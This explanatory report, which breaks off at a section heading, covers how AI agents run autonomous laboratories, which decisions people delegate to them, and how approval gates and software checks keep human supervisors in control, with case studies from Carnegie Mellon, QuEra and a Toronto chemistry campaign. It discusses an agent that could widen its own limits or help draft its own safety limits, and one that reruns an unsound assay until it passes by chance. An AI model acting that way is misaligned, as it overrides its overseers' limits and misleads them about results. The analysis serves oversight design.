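# Delegated authority and human supervision in autonomous laboratories

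## How autonomous laboratories work and what people still do in them

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, runs them on robotic equipment, analyses the measurements and uses the analysis to choose what to run next. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to try far more recipes than they could mix by hand. In earlier versions, a statistical algorithm chose the experiments. Since 2023, some laboratories have let an AI agent make some of those choices. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT), that picks its own actions and carries them out through software tools.

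Robots can run experiments overnight with nobody in the room, but a human supervisor is still responsible for the run. The supervisor may be at the bench, in another building or asleep. How the equipment is integrated strongly affects what an agent may decide without asking and whether the supervisor can catch its mistakes in time.

### One experiment through the loop

Researchers commonly split the work into a cycle of four steps: design, make, test and analyse. This division is standard in drug discovery, where Tang, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a robotic platform to shorten the cycle.

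A run at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026 went through this loop twice. The team wanted a dose-response curve, a graph of how a measured effect changes with the concentration of a substance, and used a coloured dye in place of a drug candidate. A company blog post, noze's *Model Hardware Standard* (2026), lists the equipment, and the essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (2026) describes what the agent decided.

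The first design was a stepwise dilution of dye, starting at 200 micrograms per millilitre. A liquid handler, which draws up and dispenses measured volumes through pipette tips, prepared the samples in the wells of a plate, a plastic tray of small cups. A robotic arm carried the plate to a plate reader, which takes an optical reading of each well. The arm's own scheduling software checked a folder on a computer and carried out each job file that appeared there. The agent coordinated all of these instruments, plus some monitoring cameras, across three computers with incompatible interfaces.

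The agent worked without human involvement throughout. In the first run, the readings levelled off at the highest concentrations and the curve fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation in the readings that the curve accounts for; 1 is a perfect fit.) The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the sequence again on a fresh plate. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it.

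A campaign is a series of experiments towards one objective under one set of limits, and it can be very large. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories, used the model GPT-5 to find cheaper mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and the model took about an hour per cycle to read the data and propose more. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the campaign tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the protein's cost by about 40 percent compared with an earlier published benchmark. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports the same saving but more than 30,000 experiments in six months. The two articles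 may cover different periods of the same project.

### From a goal in words to a moving part

Between a sentence typed by a scientist and a drop of liquid there is a chain of command with roughly six links.

1. **Goal.** A person states in words what the campaign is for.
2. **Plan.** The agent turns the goal into ordered steps with volumes, temperatures and times.
3. **Software command.** A program converts each step into an instruction for a particular machine. Tetsuwan, a laboratory-automation company, sells a compiler for this. According to noze, a researcher can ask for five minutes of spinning at a given speed without naming a centrifuge, and the software finds a compatible one on the network and fills in that machine's settings.
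4. **Device driver.** The driver translates a general command such as "set temperature" into the device's own language. The Carnegie Mellon drivers followed the Model Hardware Standard, a common format that Anthropic opened to a first group of laboratories in August 2026.
5. **Firmware.** This is the program stored inside the instrument. It sets the motor steps, valve timings and heater currents.
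6. **Physical motion.** A piston moves and liquid rises into the tip, or a bubble does.

Some of these links are improvised. The plate reader at Carnegie Mellon had no programming interface, so the software operated its on-screen buttons. Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the team at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory that the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, once attached a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

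Mistakes can enter at any stage, and later stages will often carry them out. When the OpenAI and Ginkgo team gave GPT-5 some new reagents, the model included so many in its design that the volumes could only add up with a negative amount of water. Simple arithmetic would catch this planning error. Ginkgo's technicians noticed it and amended the design to make it physically possible, running the experiments at a slightly larger total volume than specified.

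A robot may be unable to carry out a valid instruction file. AutoLabs, a system of language-model agents, writes instruction files for a commercial liquid handler and checks each protocol against a list of criteria before sending it. R&D World reported that in the system's final form, the files for four of five test experiments always loaded and the fifth had occasional trouble, but the physical robot could fully execute only two of the five. A liquid handler also depends on a "liquid class", a stored set of values for things like suction speed and tip depth. Technology Networks notes that these values affect how accurately the machine measures out a volume, and that the common air-cushion design is sensitive to thick, foaming or evaporating liquids. A sensible plan can therefore still deliver the wrong amount of such a liquid if someone chose the settings for water.

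Information also loses detail as it passes back up the chain. At the drug company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude was running a protein assay when bubbles in a viscous sample triggered an error. Claude received an error code, treated it as a software fault, and retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred up more foam. Researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and that the fix was to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that approach for the rest of the run. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

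A safeguard's position in this chain therefore affects which errors it can catch. A check on the plan can reject a negative volume of water but cannot detect foam. A limit in the driver or firmware can stop an arm from moving too far, whatever the plan, but won't prevent a badly chosen range of concentrations.

### Fixed automation, optimisers and agents

"Automated" covers at least three arrangements, and a missing tube rack separates them fairly well.

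Fixed automation repeats a sequence that a person programmed. If a robot arm reaches for a rack that isn't there, most scheduling software stops and waits for a person, according to Automata (2026), a company that sells such systems.

An optimisation algorithm chooses the next experiment, but people decide beforehand which ingredients may vary and over what range. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method, the algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untried recipe x, the model gives an expected result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One simple rule then picks the recipe with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where the number κ sets how strongly the search favours recipes with uncertain results. The algorithm's choices can surprise people, but it cannot add a step to the protocol or help when a rack is lost.

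A language-model agent can look for missing labware. In Automata's demonstration, the scheduler called on Claude when a rack was missing. Claude confirmed the problem through cameras on the bench, and the system found the rack in the centrifuge. Claude then sent back a recovery sequence, which was to pick up the rack, put it on the scanner and retry the scan. The scheduler assessed the sequence, replanned the run and carried on with no operator involved. Automata is describing its own product, and one staged fault is weak evidence of how often the method works. The company also reports that misplaced labware accounts for roughly 80 percent of its robotic-arm errors.

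Real laboratories mix the three. An agent can even write a fixed program. QuEra, a quantum-computer company, had Claude develop a script that brings a laser back to its proper frequency after a disturbance. The agent experimented on a live laser overnight, unattended, but the finished script runs without a model making each decision, and it succeeded 695 times out of 700. A person can read such a script before trusting it but can't read in advance what an agent will do next, so a supervisor needs to know whether the AI did its work during development or is still choosing actions during the run.

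In 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist became the first AI system to design, plan and execute a chemistry experiment, according to its developers' announcement in Lab Manager, *Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*. By late 2026, the use of such agents had spread well beyond one research group. The A-Lab has a custom agent that interprets results and proposes the next round, and the laboratory iterates around 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Ginkgo has sold remote access to its robots since March 2026, from $39 a run. It is also due to build a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy, which should open by 2030. Makers of liquid handlers and robotic arms are adding support for agents to their products. The latest deployments are still early, as Buntz (2026) says in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, and several are pilots on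 a single instrument or assay.

### What people still do

In Ginkgo's laboratory, one-armed robots stand in glass cases, a track carries materials between them, and a large screen shows the day's colour-coded schedule. An arm lifts each plate from the track onto the next device, as co-founder Jason Kelly explained in the radio report carried by WNMU-FM (2026). Kelly and fellow founder Reshma Shetty both told NPR that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints. Shetty used to rush the design of an experiment to leave time for pipetting, but now spends longer on the design because robots can do the rest overnight.

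At the A-Lab, people also decide what to test next, refine the machines and repair them. After midnight, the laboratory heats powders in ovens, grinds them and examines them with X-rays while no one is in the building's basement rooms. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out, the sequence halts, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the fault. This is probably as routine as Sisson's account makes it sound, but it leaves a decision about a stopped physical process to someone who has just woken up and can see only what the cameras show.

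Other repairs have to be done by hand. Automata says software can diagnose faults such as a wrongly set-up liquid-handling deck or a room too hot for its incubator, but an operator may have to fix them. QuEra found that Claude could not work out what had gone wrong when the laser hardware itself failed.

Tetsuwan used an agent-run system to measure pollution in San Pedro Creek, California, with qPCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. A camera detected bubbles in a reagent tube, and the system began a recovery. According to Tetsuwan's own report, summarised in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the system sealed the plate and sent a Slack message asking a human operator to carry it to a centrifuge that the robot could not reach. After the spin, it asked the operator to carry the plate back.

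According to the same essay, Anthropic's version describes the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands, but doesn't mention that a person carried the sample to it. In noze's version, the system proposed the move over Slack, and the sample was in a tube instead of a plate. These accounts are mostly compatible. The agent could operate the centrifuge but could not load it, so a person had to do that. The discrepancy between plate and tube is minor, but leaving out the person is more serious, because anyone who read only the shorter version would wrongly conclude that this recovery could happen in an empty building.

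Claims of autonomy are much easier to judge alongside a record of how many times a person touched the equipment, supplied a fact or changed the design, and how long the run paused each time. The Carnegie Mellon run had no such interventions, while the Tetsuwan recovery required a person to cross a room at least twice.

### Four kinds of harm

An autonomous run can go wrong in ways that call for quite different protection.

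The gravest risk is injury or release. Robotic arms, furnaces, solvents and live cultures can all hurt people. An empty room puts fewer people within reach, but a spill there may go unnoticed for longer. Deliberate misuse is a separate worry. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR that AI could let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. Preventing this depends mainly on controlling who gets access to a laboratory, and watching robots more closely would do little to help.

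Damaged equipment can be expensive even when it endangers no one. In QuEra's project, the agent controlled about $0.7 million of precision hardware, within limits that people had set.

**Lost samples** can be worth more than the machine that ruined them. Automata warns that one error during an overnight cell culture could set a laboratory back by months. Equipment can ruin samples even when it is working properly. A laser within its rated power can bleach a specimen, and a liquid handler can use up the last of an irreplaceable sample while dispensing accurately.

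Experiments can also produce **invalid results when every machine works properly**. Tetsuwan tested how precisely its robots pipette, using 9,143 dispenses under 1,508 conditions. The company found that roughly a third of the variation came from water evaporating from wells at the edge of the plate. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the team. Researchers had to redesign the measurement to isolate pipetting precision, for instance by filling wells to a constant volume beforehand and randomising the order of dispensing.

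In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. Interlocks and emergency stops do not prevent this kind of harm, because misread data sets off no alarm. The harm also grows with throughput, since a laboratory that works 100 times as fast as a person can accumulate misread data 100 times as fast.

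### The incident record

Documented accidents in autonomous laboratories are hard to find, and there is no well-documented injury or hazardous release. The published accounts of the A-Lab, Ginkgo and the 2026 agent pilots describe jams, spills, foam and an impossible recipe, which are ordinary faults or at most near misses.

That is only mildly reassuring, because few such laboratories exist and agents have run physical equipment for only a short time. Most of the detail comes from the companies and research teams involved, who choose what to publish and have no common system for reporting near misses. Even the successes they report can differ. In the pipetting project, Tetsuwan reported that its improved model beat the manufacturer's specification in 33 of 45 test sessions, while Anthropic's announcement gave the number as 31. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for publication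 of every trial, including excluded ones, with the types of failure and the human help each trial needed. Until laboratories publish such records, nobody can calculate an accident rate for autonomous laboratories or compare it with the rate in ordinary ones.

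## Which decisions are handed to the agent

When the Carnegie Mellon agent reran its dye experiment, it made three decisions without asking anyone. It judged the first curve too poor to keep, used a fresh plate, and changed the range of concentrations. A laboratory could allow any one of these and forbid the other two, so *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* counts them as three separate grants of authority.

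Delegated authority is the set of decisions that an agent may make and carry out without asking a person. People often talk about it as an amount, as if one agent simply had more of it than another. A list of permissions is more useful, and eight of them cover most of what happens in an autonomous laboratory:

1. Choose the question: decide what the campaign should find out.
2. Choose the next experiment: pick the next recipe, sample or setting to try.
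3. Change a parameter: alter a temperature, time or concentration in an approved procedure.
4. Use up material: spend reagents, plates, samples or instrument time.
5. Reject a result: treat a measurement as faulty or too poor, and leave it out.
6. Recover from a fault: retry a failed step or work around it.
7. Stop: end a run early and leave the equipment and samples in a harmless condition.
8. Change the limits: widen a permitted range, raise a budget or lift a prohibition.

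One command can involve several of these permissions. Instrument software commonly divides commands into "read" and "write", but some measurements classed as "read" consume part of the sample or expose it to damaging light. An agent with only read permission can therefore still use up material.

Permission to change the limits needs special care because an agent that holds it can give itself the other seven permissions. An agent can also gain this permission without anyone noticing. In the Model Hardware Standard, an instrument's driver produces a reference file that includes the safety limits the driver will enforce. The driver builds this file from users' written descriptions, which Anthropic notes they can supply by chatting with an agent that interviews them about their equipment. An agent may therefore help draft the limits on agents without anyone noticing, unless somebody checks the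 finished file.

Different agents in one laboratory can hold different permissions. The University of Oxford's *Developing AI agents for self-driving quantum laboratories* describes a system in which some agents translated instructions into code, others evaluated data, and a central agent managed execution. Together they calibrated qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, about as well as expert researchers. A laboratory with this structure could let the evaluating agents reject results but not order new runs.

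### Actions and discretion

A person can delegate an action, such as heating a sample to 60 °C for ten minutes, or discretion over how to reach a goal, such as finding a temperature that gives a good yield. Someone who approves the action knows what will happen if the equipment works, but approving the goal means accepting a range of possible actions, most of which nobody will inspect beforehand.

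If an agent can choose among ten values for each of 12 settings in a procedure, there are a trillion (10¹²) possible combinations, too many for a supervisor to review one by one. The supervisor has to review the permitted ranges instead, and work out what the worst combination inside them could do.

Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford and co-founder of LabOS, a laboratory AI venture, would give agents very little discretion. Cong told GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, that scientists should instruct an agent to ask for human approval for any action the protocol does not explicitly state. Under that rule, the Carnegie Mellon agent would have had to ask before halving the top concentration.

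A protocol can include conditional steps. If it specifies one rerun at half the top concentration when the fit is below 0.9, a person has already approved the rerun and the agent only carries it out. This is a practical way to keep overnight work moving, but it only covers situations that someone anticipated.

Carnegie Mellon's workflow went further by having the agent evaluate the curve and decide whether to adjust the range. The team intended the agent to make this decision, so it did not overstep. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that the team doesn't explain who set the limits of this discretion, which parameters and materials it covered, or when the agent would have had to call a person.

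### Why the Carnegie Mellon rerun needed more than one permission

Cutting the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre was a sensible correction for a dye, because the saturated wells gave little useful information. An expert would probably have done the same.

With a real drug, the same correction could spoil the experiment. Pharmacologists often describe a dose-response curve with the Hill equation:

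E(C) = E_max · Cʰ / (EC₅₀ʰ + Cʰ)

Here E is the effect at concentration C, E_max is the largest effect the drug can produce, EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half of that effect, and h sets the steepness of the curve. The plateau at high concentrations determines E_max. Suppose EC₅₀ is 100 micrograms per millilitre and h is 1. Wells at 200 would show two thirds of the maximum effect, while a range that ends at 100 would reach only half. A curve fitted to the shorter range could still match its points well, but it would leave the drug's maximum effect, and therefore its potency, poorly determined.

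An agent that has learned to treat a flat top on a curve as a measurement fault needs to know what is in the wells. Permission to change the concentration range could reasonably depend on that. The Carnegie Mellon team chose a dye because it was safe and easy to see, so the demonstration is weak evidence about whether the agent would choose correctly with a drug.

An agent that is allowed to reject results can rerun an unsound assay until it passes by chance. If such an assay passes, with an R² above 0.9, in one run out of five, the agent has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, chance of a pass within three attempts. Limiting the number of reruns helps, as does keeping the discarded data available to readers. The Carnegie Mellon team reported the one plate it discarded. It also showed that its system blocked six deliberately induced equipment faults, but checking for a missing plate or a disconnected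 camera does not make a rerun statistically sound.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers were trying to describe shared control long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater machines and proposed ten levels of automation. In the form that later researchers usually cite, they run as follows:

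1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
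9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it judges this necessary.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one for a laboratory that runs at night, because an unanswered message blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. QuEra's agent sometimes paused overnight waiting for confirmation, as a level 5 system does when nobody is awake to reply. From level 7 upwards the computer no longer needs consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person is told.

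The scale does not specify which part of the work it describes. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In a laboratory, these stages might be reading a plate, fitting a curve, choosing the next concentration and pipetting it.

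Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the levels. A designer should first consider the effects on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, overreliance and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. They accepted a high level of automation for collecting and analyzing information if it was reliable, but advised no more than a moderate level for decisions with serious consequences. They had systems such as air traffic control in mind, and their advice applies best to laboratory decisions that are hard to reverse, and much less to choosing the next dilution of a cheap dye.

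### One laboratory, scored stage by stage

At the University of Washington, the doctoral student Zihao Song had an agent monitor a run of qPCR, a DNA-copying procedure. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent follows the amplification curve, identifies its pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and sets the instrument to hold at 4 °C.

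A rough scoring of this arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | The system tracks the amplification curve | 7 |
| Analyse it | The agent identifies the pattern and reports it | 7 |
| Select a decision | The agent asks, and the researcher chooses | 5 |
| Carry it out | The agent halts the reaction and starts the cold hold | 7 |

The average is 6.5. But at level 6 the agent would stop the reaction unless somebody objected, and at level 7 it would stop the reaction and report afterwards. The Washington agent does neither. The average misses the one stage where a person has the final word, and that is the stage a supervisor most needs to know about. (Averaging is doubtful anyway, since the levels are ranks and the distances between them have no fixed size.)

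Short descriptions can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's announcement describes an agent that "halts the procedure at the right moment" but does not mention that the agent asks the researcher a question, so a reader would reasonably place the decision at level 7.

The question also has a deadline. Each qPCR cycle can nearly double the amount of DNA, so five extra cycles can multiply it by up to 32. An answer that arrives half an hour late may be useless, so the laboratory has to decide beforehand whether the reaction should continue or stop if nobody replies. Choosing to stop would turn the arrangement into level 6, even though the researcher might see the same message.

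Anthropic's own biology laboratory has nearly the opposite profile. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents had "only high-level direction" from its scientists and that human scientists perform all of the laboratory work. The analysis was highly automated, and the physical work was at level 1. The agents had wide discretion over where to look, which a count of the laboratory's robots would not show.

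### Scales for self-driving laboratories

Researchers have since proposed scales specifically for self-driving laboratories. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) use a six-level scale much like the one for self-driving cars. The levels are no autonomy (0), research assistance (1), partial autonomy (2), conditional autonomy (3), highly autonomous research (4) and an "AI scientist" (5). They place most automation of bioprocesses, such as growing engineered microbes to make a chemical, at levels 1 and 2.

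Such a scale is useful for comparing a whole field with what it was five years ago. It works less well for a single laboratory, as their own example shows. They imagine a laboratory that engineers microbes and has fully automated three core processes: building strains, growing them, and measuring what they produce. An AI system uses the stored data to decide what to do next. Five supporting processes have varying degrees of automation, and people knock out genes entirely by hand.

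The core processes in such a hybrid laboratory would be at levels 3 to 5, and the partly automated and manual ones at level 1 or 2. Calling the whole laboratory "level 3" would describe very few of its processes. A safety officer who relied on that label could miss that people regularly reach into a space where robots move. Gary Tom and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem in a review for *Chemical Reviews* by rating hardware and software separately, but one still can't tell from a software rating whether the agent may throw away a plate.

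### QuEra's recovery program and its tuning agent

QuEra used the same agent on the same kind of laser in two arrangements, which show why the list of permissions has to specify when it applies.

After a disturbance, one of QuEra's lasers can settle into a neighbouring mode, a different stable frequency at which it looks properly locked. Returning the control knob to its earlier position doesn't bring the laser back. Recovery requires sweeping a coarse control past a threshold, easing off to catch the right mode, and then checking the result against an absolute wavelength reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and has sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

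QuEra had a script that copied the expert's steps. According to noze, it worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds. To improve it, the team set up four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. The first proposed a hypothesis, the second wrote it into the script, the third ran the script on the live laser, and the last read the log and decided what to change. This cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree, which reads the instruments and adjusts only the controls needed to correct the particular disturbance.

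During this development work, the agent could choose experiments, change laser settings and rewrite the recovery procedure within limits that people had set. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that people set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. Since the passes ran unattended, some of that review must have come after the agent had already changed the laser's settings. The review was still valuable because Evgeny Ostroumov, a laser specialist, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong.

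The finished program has far less authority. It classifies the disturbance, runs the matching recovery and reports success only if both the lock signal and the wavelength are correct. With no agent involved, it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, which covered seven classes of induced disturbance with 100 trials each. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for easier faults and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. All five failures had the same cause in the test equipment, and the program correctly did not report success in any of them.

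These are strong results for the program, but they do not measure the success rate of an agent that makes recovery decisions live, and they depend on the faults that QuEra chose to induce. The laser also jumped modes on its own 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time. That is encouraging, though 43 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 7 percent.

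Tuning the laser is a separate job, and the agent takes part throughout. It changes twelve interdependent settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency, measures the noise across the whole spectrum, and decides what to try next. QuEra reports roughly 12,500 evaluations. The system detected and reversed every setting that lost the lock, and none of them made the laser jump modes. In a test of about 19 hours after the tuning, the lock never dropped, whereas about 30 drops would be expected at the earlier rate of 1.6 an hour.

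The team then compared the agent's tuning with a specialist's, using an instrument that had not been used in the optimisation. The two were indistinguishable across most of the frequency range, but the specialist's tuning left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that the usual instruments do not show. The agent's settings suppressed this resonance about a thousandfold. The overall noise reduction depends on the measure, with QuEra reporting a fivefold reduction in frequency noise and Anthropic a tenfold reduction in the error signal that the agent was optimising.

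noze concludes from the pilots that the agent's job is to produce a fixed program and then leave. That is a good description of the recovery work. It doesn't fit QuEra's tuning, the Carnegie Mellon rerun or the Washington qPCR run, all of which had an agent making judgements during operation. QuEra plans to package the tuning as a standalone tool too.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Some of the people building these systems want laboratories to run without humans. Fortune (2026) introduced the Model Hardware Standard by describing microscopes that search for molecules at all hours, "no humans necessary". Buntz reports that Alek Kemeny of Anthropic presented the standard as a step towards making a century of progress in a decade.

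The practical case for autonomy rests largely on scarce labour. Song estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing one at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of work. QuEra makes a similar argument about expertise, because each new generation of its machines contains more lasers and customers may install them where no laser physicist works. The company cannot run many machines if every lost lock needs several minutes of an expert's time, day or night. The hidden resonance suggests that autonomy could also improve quality, because a specialist who tunes by eye can miss what a full measurement would catch.

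*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* favours explicit limits but also concedes that, to be judged fairly, an agent should be compared with the laboratory's existing routine, which has its own errors, delays and plate changes at four in the morning.

Cong calls the self-driving laboratory a bad idea and argues that scientists should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles execution. Cong worries most about interpretation, because language models sometimes invent material to return an answer, as they have done with citations. Cong compares the arrangement to a driverless car whose passenger chooses the destination, and cites a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The comparison supports handing over execution but offers little support for keeping people in charge of interpretation, which has no obvious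 counterpart in a car.

Helleckes and colleagues give practical reasons for expecting hybrid laboratories. Some processes cannot be automated, some would cost too much to automate, and others come up too rarely to be worth the effort. Many biology laboratories also lack people with robotics skills. Ashu Singhal of Benchling, which sells laboratory software, makes the same prediction in R&D World. Singhal divides experiments roughly into thirds: repetitive work worth automating in-house, work worth sending to an outside contractor, and one-off experiments that may never be worth automating.

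These economic reasons may weaken as robots become cheaper and agents take over the programming. Carnegie Mellon needed about eight hours to write its drivers and reach a finished curve, while a vendor's integration typically takes several weeks. The safety reasons should last longer. Helleckes and colleagues give the examples of an unattended laboratory making a virus more dangerous or producing a controlled drug, and more capable equipment would make both risks worse.

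Arco Bast, the Janelia scientist who helped create the standard, welcomes it because it lets scientists concentrate on scientific questions. Cong also wants people to concentrate on those questions, and both would let machines do the pipetting. The two camps disagree mainly over who chooses the next experiment, who rejects a result and who decides what the findings mean.

QuEra's tuning is a favourable case for giving an agent the first two of these permissions. The system could measure success within moments and reverse a bad setting, no irreplaceable sample was at stake, and a separate instrument could check the outcome. Much of biology offers none of these advantages. After Anthropic announced its enzyme system, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had already discovered the pattern. Other biologists objected that spotting an odd cluster of genes is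 often easy and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The 950 agents searched for 21 hours, but establishing the function of what they found will take experiments, which people still carry out at Anthropic's laboratory.

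## Approval before the agent acts

A laboratory can keep control of a decision by requiring a person to approve an action or a campaign before the agent starts it. It can require approval for every action, only for risky ones, or once for a whole campaign.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, found that the agents typically run from start to finish before the user inspects the result. That is fine for a draft document, which the user can still correct, but a laboratory sample may be gone by then.

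### What each form of approval can catch

Someone who approves every action sees one request at a time, such as a command to inject a sample or heat a plate. The agent waits for each approval, so the delay grows with the number of steps, but the person can catch a wrong temperature or sample before the agent acts.

Errors spread over several steps are harder to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. A laboratory equivalent might be a request to empty some ethanol into a waste bottle. This is routine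 unless an earlier step put nitric acid in the same bottle, in which case the mixture can produce enough gas to burst it.

A single action can also include many steps. At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, an operator must approve anything the agent writes to the control system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the agent wrote a script to move sets of magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the beam. The operator could read the plan and the code beforehand, but approving the script meant approving many movements at once. The delay for approval was easy to justify because the agent had cut the preparation from hours to minutes, and losing the beam would have set work back at least 30 minutes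 and disrupted dozens of other experiments.

If a person approves only risky actions, routine work continues without delay and the approver sees far fewer requests, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as risky. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes control software for an X-ray station at the same accelerator. The operator must approve before the software's agent moves a motor beyond a set distance or issues a destructive command such as abort-and-reset.

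Requiring approval when a motor move exceeds a threshold misses errors in requests that look routine. A scientist at that station asked the agent to build a control panel and named the motors in ordinary words. The agent flagged one doubtful match but assigned another name to the wrong device without warning, and the scientist had to correct both. A similar mix-up in a direct command could move the wrong motor by less than the threshold without triggering a prompt. Pandolfi and colleagues rely on the motor controllers and independent safety systems, rather than these prompts, to prevent damage or injury.

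Other laboratories require human approval for different actions. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes a system that runs measurements if a fixed program finds their settings within range, but needs human approval for any change to the control code or instrument drivers. At Duke University, software simulates each script the agent writes and compares every hardware operation with the limits for that device. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, reserve human approval mainly for operations that could cause irreversible damage and for instruments the simulation doesn't cover. One approval can allow repeated use and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it. This avoids repeated identical prompts, but the person giving approval sees the conditions only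 before the first use.

Approving a whole campaign adds one delay, at the start. The approver sees the objective, the method, the materials and the budget, and can catch an unsuitable method or a plan that would use too much sample. They cannot catch mistakes the agent makes once the campaign is running, such as acting on a misread result.

### The Toronto campaign

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested campaign approval on a real instrument in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026). They connected an agent to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry system, which separates a mixture and helps identify its components by mass. They wanted to know which oxidant, and how much of it, would turn p-toluidine into the most azo dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared all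 28 wells by hand. During the campaign, the agent chose the order of measurements, interpreted the results and flagged failed samples.

The researcher described the campaign's purpose, and the agent drafted the limits. An approval card then showed the objective, the wells the agent could use, the instrument method and the maximum number of injections. The approved limits also fixed the injection volume. If the researcher had clicked Deny, the plan would have remained a draft that the agent could revise.

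A separate switch enabled the agent to act. The researcher could turn it off at any time, which would stop the agent before it next changed anything in the laboratory. Because the switch is separate, a researcher can approve a plan before the instrument is ready and later withdraw the agent's access without rewriting the plan.

Even with both permissions, the agent had no direct access to the instrument. Each request went through a chain of software checks:

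1. On the laboratory server, the software checked the request's settings, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the approved limits and the instrument method.
2. The database service confirmed that the researcher had access to the project and that the sample existed, then created a measurement record.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked its state, its queue and its list of approved methods.
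4. After submission, the software checked the run's status to detect a failed launch.

The agent made 465 tool calls, meaning requests to software for anything from reading a file to starting a measurement. The checks refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. After the refusal, the agent posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. The other 11 were more mundane:

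- three repeated an identical call;
- three asked for a well that was already in the queue;
- two tried to create a campaign that already existed;
- two came while another session was using the instrument;
- one came when the queue was full.

Software is well suited to catching errors like these. A person reviewing a request to inject a particular well would have to check the queue separately to know that the well was already in it.

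The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign's timeline, so this stretch shows that the agent could keep working within its limits but did little to test whether the checks would stop it.

The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, and potassium permanganate at the highest strength clearly performed best. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and permanganate also performed far better than the alternatives in a separate analysis of the same data with the manufacturer's software.

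### How the injection limit changed

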